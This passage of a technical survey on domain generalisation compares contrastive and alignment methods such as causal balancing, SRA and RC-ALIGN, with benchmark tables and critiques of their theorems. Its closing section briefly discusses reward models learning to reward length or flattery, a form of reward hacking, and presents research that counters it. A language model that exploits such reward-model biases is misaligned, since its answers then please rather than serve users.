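Two early variants are SelfReg and PCL. SelfReg drops the negative examples and only pulls same-class examples together, so the classification loss alone has to keep the classes separate. PCL (proxy-based contrastive learning) keeps the negatives but replaces each example's same-class partner with a learned vector, or proxy, for the whole class. A photograph and a sketch of a dog then both move towards the dog proxy instead of towards each other, so a badly chosen pair matters less.

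The gains over simpler methods are small. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, list average accuracies over the seven DomainBed datasets of 67.3% for SelfReg, 66.6% for ERM and 67.5% for CORAL, which uses no pairs. In a comparison by Yeom and colleagues over four of these datasets, PCL averages 72.6%, compared with 68.9% for ERM and 72.0% for SWAD, which aligns nothing.

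Neither loss depends on whether two examples share a spurious attribute. Correct-n-Contrast pulls together same-class examples that differ in the spurious attribute and pushes apart examples of different classes that share it. If the attribute hasn't been recorded, the method uses an ordinary classifier's predictions in its place, assuming that this classifier relies on the attribute.

Colored MNIST shows why the choice of pairs matters. In the usual setup, colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other. A random same-class pair with one image from each domain therefore has the same colour with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so only 26% of such pairs penalise the use of colour. If every pair differs in colour, the penalty on colour is almost four times as large. But this requires examples in which the shortcut feature doesn't match its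 usual class, and the shifted X-rays contain none.

### Balanced batches instead of a penalty

Wang's group matches examples of *different* classes. They assume that the label Y and a hidden feature Z, such as colour or drawing style, together produce the image, and that only the frequencies of Y and the link between Y and Z change across domains. Their method, causal balancing, builds training batches in which Z carries no information about Y. For a red digit labelled 3, it adds red digits with other labels from the same domain. The method uses no matching penalty. To reduce the classification loss, the model has to separate images of the same colour, so colour no longer helps.

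*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* builds similar batches, for example by pairing a cow on grass with a camel on grass. Its batches keep the class proportions of the training set, whereas causal balancing aims for classes of equal size.

Causal balancing has three steps:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns hidden variables from which it can reconstruct the data, estimates Z for each image.
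2. The method calculates the propensity score, which is the probability of each class given Z in that domain. Statisticians use the same score to compare treated and untreated patients who were equally likely to receive a treatment.
3. For each sampled image, the method picks *a* other classes at random. From each, it adds the image with the closest propensity score.

With m classes and exact matches, the probability of a label given Z in the new batch is

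$$\hat P(y\mid Z)=\frac{1}{a+1}\left(\frac{a}{m-1}+\frac{m-a-1}{m-1}\,P(y\mid Z)\right)$$

Suppose there are ten classes, and images of a given colour have one particular label with probability 0.9. One partner per image reduces this probability to 0.46, four reduce it to 0.19, and nine reduce it to 0.10, the level of chance. Real matches are inexact, so extra partners also add noise. In a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, accuracy rose with the first few partners, then levelled off and declined slightly.

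Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier for balanced data has the lowest worst-case loss among classifiers that are optimal for some domain. The proof requires domains so varied that each competing classifier does worse than guessing in at least one of them. It also assumes that Y and Z can be separated using the image.

A second theorem gives conditions for recovering Z up to a simple transformation. If Z has n dimensions and each needs k statistics to describe its distribution, there must be more than nk combinations of class and training domain. For normal distributions, k is 2, so Colored MNIST, with two classes and two training domains, meets this requirement only if Z has one dimension. VLCS, with five classes and three training domains, allows up to seven dimensions, and DomainNet, with 345 classes and five training domains, allows up to 862.

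The results follow this pattern to some extent. These are test accuracies with training-domain validation, where "ten colours" is the harder version of Colored MNIST:

| Data | ERM | ERM, balanced | CORAL | CORAL, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colours | 14.3% | 69.8% | 13.1% | 70.1% |
| Colored MNIST, reversed domain | 10.0% | 37.6% | 9.9% | 57.2% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
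| DomainNet | 40.9% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| Average of seven DomainBed datasets | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |

On the ten-colour data, balancing comes close to the 75% possible without colour. With two classes, the best result is only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the gain in the DomainBed average. Without it, balancing adds about 0.5 points to ERM and 0.1 to CORAL.

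Causal balancing therefore seems most useful when the autoencoder can find one simple spurious feature. It also requires every value of Z to occur with every label, a condition the shifted X-rays don't meet.

### Grouping examples by prediction

Vuong and colleagues address the conflict between marginal matching and accuracy under label shift. Their method, subspace representation alignment (SRA), compares domains only within groups of inputs that receive the same prediction. For a group g and two domains d and d′, they prove that

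$$D\big(P_{d,g}(Y),P_{d',g}(Y)\big)\ \le\ D\big(P_{d,g}(\Phi),P_{d',g}(\Phi)\big)+L_{d,g}+L_{d',g}$$

where D is a distance between distributions and L is the classification loss in the group. This has the same form as the earlier label-shift bounds, applied within one group.

By the same theorem, the left side *is* zero when the groups come from a classifier that is optimal in every training domain. Suppose such a classifier, optimal under cross-entropy loss, gives a group of patients a 0.8 probability of pneumonia. Then 80% of the group has pneumonia at each hospital, so there is no label shift within the group. Alignment and accuracy no longer conflict, even if pneumonia is much more common at one hospital overall.

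Matching within true classes also removes this conflict, but it can penalise useful features that SRA would not. For example, a class-conditional penalty discourages using the dense patch in the earlier hospital example. SRA would put all patients with a dense patch in one group, where the finding is identical at both hospitals, so the penalty would be zero.

The guarantee assumes that the classifier is optimal in every training domain, but the practical method forms groups with the classifier it is still training. The theorem also does not show that SRA removes shortcuts. If lung position predicts the label perfectly in training, grouping by prediction gives the same groups as grouping by lung position, and a representation that encodes only this shortcut is not penalised.

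SRA uses the same type of adversarial distance as DANN and CDANN, so comparing the three gives some indication of the value of the grouping:

| Method | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 78.6% | 65.9% | 46.7% | 38.3% | 62.6% |
| CDANN | 77.5% | 65.8% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 62.0% |
| SRA | 76.4% | 66.4% | 49.5% | 44.5% | 64.6% |

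Vuong's group describes SRA as better than every baseline on every dataset, but it did not beat every baseline on VLCS. The average gain is more convincing because it persists when SWAD is added. SWAD alone reached 66.9%, SWAD with DANN or CDANN reached 66.8%, and SWAD with SRA reached 67.9%.

### Changes in class frequencies and in features

RC-ALIGN, the 2026 method by Yeom and colleagues, starts from a bound with a separate term for each kind of shift. Let R be the average loss on the training domains, R_y the loss on class y, and R_new the loss on a new domain. Then

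$$R_{\text{new}}\le R+\sum_y\big|P_{\text{new}}(y)-P(y)\big|\,R_y+C\sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y)\,W_1\big(P_{\text{new}}(\Phi\mid y),P(\Phi\mid y)\big)$$

The constant C limits how quickly the loss can change with Φ. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the loss is 0.1 on a common class and 0.3 on a rare one, and their shares change from 80% and 20% to 50% each. The training loss is 0.14 and the class-frequency term is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the features of each class stay the same, the bound is the sum of these, 0.26, and the actual loss is 0.20. Reducing the loss on both classes would reduce the harm from the change in frequencies.

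RC-ALIGN therefore relies on the ordinary classification loss to limit the class-frequency term. For the feature term, it adds a contrastive loss that pulls each example towards the average representation of its class in every other training domain and away from the averages of other classes. Each average combines several images, so an unusual image has less influence than it would in a random pair. Rare classes remain difficult because a batch may contain only a few of their images.

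The training procedure also simulates a new domain by holding out one of the training domains. It updates a temporary copy of the network on the others, then uses the copy's loss on the held-out domain to update the original network. Finally, it uses manifold mixup, which blends the hidden features of different examples.

Another theorem in the paper states that the contrastive loss bounds the feature term, but the bound is trivial. It includes the diameter of the feature space, which is the largest possible distance between two representations. The feature term is a weighted average of Wasserstein distances and can never exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold whatever the contrastive loss was.

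The empirical support is better, though limited. On VLCS, the contrastive loss had a correlation of 0.69 with the gap between target error and training-domain error. Yeom's group measured both every ten steps in the same training runs, so the measurements are not independent. Their comparison of the method's components is more useful:

| Training on VLCS | Average accuracy | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
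| ERM | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| Simulated new domains only | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| ERM with contrastive alignment | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Alignment and simulated domains | 80.2% | 67.4% |
| Full RC-ALIGN | 81.0% | 68.5% |

Alignment alone accounts for 2.1 of the 3.5 points gained over ERM. This is fairly direct evidence, though from only one dataset, that aligning classes can help on natural images. Across four datasets, RC-ALIGN averaged 73.0%, one point above SWAD, and took 1.45 times as long to train as ERM.

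RC-ALIGN also had the highest average accuracy on five datasets in which class frequencies vary sharply between domains. On the DomainNet version, it reached 63.8%, against 58.6% for ERM and 61.7% for BoDA, the earlier method that introduced the contrastive loss. However, these results may be weak evidence of accuracy on unseen domains. ERM scored 97.1% on the PACS version but only 85.5% on standard PACS, which suggests that the networks had already trained on the test styles.

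### Contrastive learning as a transport problem

A contrastive loss can be written as a comparison between two tables of matches. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem*, connect it to optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The first table holds the network's similarities between examples and candidate partners, converted to shares. The second is the target, which in ordinary contrastive learning matches each example only with its own augmented copy.

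The standard loss makes each row of the first table sum to 1 but leaves the columns free. Suppose two images have these exponentiated similarities to two candidates, and each image's true partner has the same number:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 3 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives both images a share of 0.75 for candidate 1. Alternately rescaling rows and columns until both sum to 1 gives 0.5 everywhere, so candidate 1 is no longer a stronger match than the other candidate for either image. The contrastive loss drops from 1.67 to 1.39. This kind of rescaling might also help MatchDG, whose nearest-neighbour step can assign one partner to many images, but Chen's group did not test that.

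For data from several domains, they change the target to

$$T_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & i=j\\ \alpha & i\ne j,\ \text{same domain}\\ \beta & i\ne j,\ \text{different domains}\end{cases}$$

A positive α pulls examples of the same domain together, and a positive β pulls examples of different domains together. The formula ignores class, so β applies to a photograph of a dog and a sketch of a house as well as to a photograph and a sketch of a dog. With labels, the same framework could restrict the target to same-class pairs and would then resemble random matching within a class.

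To test the target, Chen and colleagues trained a network on PACS without labels, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to predict the class and the domain. As α − β increased, domain accuracy rose from 72.1% to 95.2%, while class accuracy did not fall. The target therefore controls how much domain information remains in Φ. They do not mention holding out a style, so the results are not evidence that removing this information helps on unseen domains.

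### When class means move

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, study how a contrastively trained network Φ transfers to a shifted domain. Their classifier scores each class by the inner product of Φ(x) and the class mean. If Φ(x) has length at most R and each class mean moves by at most ε, the difference between two class scores changes by at most 2Rε. The same bound holds for the change in the hinge and logistic losses.

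Two problems weaken the resulting guarantee. The paper's final formulas subtract 2Rε from the bound on the loss, although the argument requires adding it, and this would make larger shifts look beneficial. The proof also uses class means from the new domain but inputs from the pretraining data, so it doesn't bound the loss on images from the new domain.

The theory does not analyse cross-domain pairs. It does suggest that methods should bring class means together, as the mean term of C-CORAL does, without necessarily removing the variation within each class. The experiments on PACS give partial support. The accuracies below are for class means estimated from five labelled samples, using a network trained without labels:

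| Style | Shift in class means | Accuracy with two classes | Accuracy with seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 3.43 | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| Art painting | 4.65 | 74.9% | 23.6% |
| Cartoon | 5.50 | 71.7% | 36.7% |
| Sketch | 7.72 | 65.4% | 26.1% |

With two classes, accuracy falls as the shift grows, but with seven, accuracy is highest on cartoons, which have the second-largest shift. Alvandi and Rezaei's conclusion that the shift accurately predicts performance on PACS is therefore too strong.

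### Density bins instead of classes

Label shift also causes problems in crowd counting, although the task has no fixed classes. Dense crowds may be more common in one domain than another, so forcing the overall distributions of Φ to match can remove the information needed to count people. In *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore divide images into regions by crowd density and align only regions in the same density bin.

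They prove that if Φ has the same distribution within each bin in both domains, its overall distributions differ by no more than the bin frequencies do. The two differences are equal if the bin can be determined from Φ. After perfect alignment within bins, any remaining difference therefore comes from how common each density is in each domain. The same argument applies to classes.

The main version of the method is for domain adaptation, and it estimates densities in the new domain from the network's own predictions. The table shows the average counting error for transfers between the two parts of ShanghaiTech, a crowd dataset:

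| What the method aligns | Error, A to B | Error, B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6 | 169.4 |
| All features together | 43.5 | 130.7 |
| Background and foreground separately | 41.3 | 125.2 |
| Several density bins | 26.5 | 151.6 |
| Several bins, full method | 17.8 | 108.8 |

Aligning everything helped in one direction and hurt in the other. Separating the foreground from the background barely changed this, perhaps because the foreground still mixed sparse and dense crowds. The full method did best in both directions. It adds a term that requires the predictions for separate regions to sum to the prediction for the whole image. A shorter controlled test found that this term had almost no effect, so it is unclear why the full method did better.

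For domain generalisation, Liang and colleagues make two altered copies of each labelled image and penalise differences between the network's responses to them within each density bin. The copies are known same-object pairs, like the augmented pairs in MDGHybrid. The method reduced the counting error of an existing network, MPCount, from 216.3 to 90.5 on a transfer from fog and haze to snow, but raised it from 31.3 to 37.2 in the opposite direction.

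### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers and is usually trained on people's choices between two answers. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery instead of quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies counterfactual invariance to this problem.

As with the helpfulness of reviews, the text causes the label, so a common cause calls for marginal invariance, while selection calls for invariance within each label. A third possibility is that length directly influences people's choices. A reward model that ignores length will then predict those choices less accurately, even if it judges quality better.
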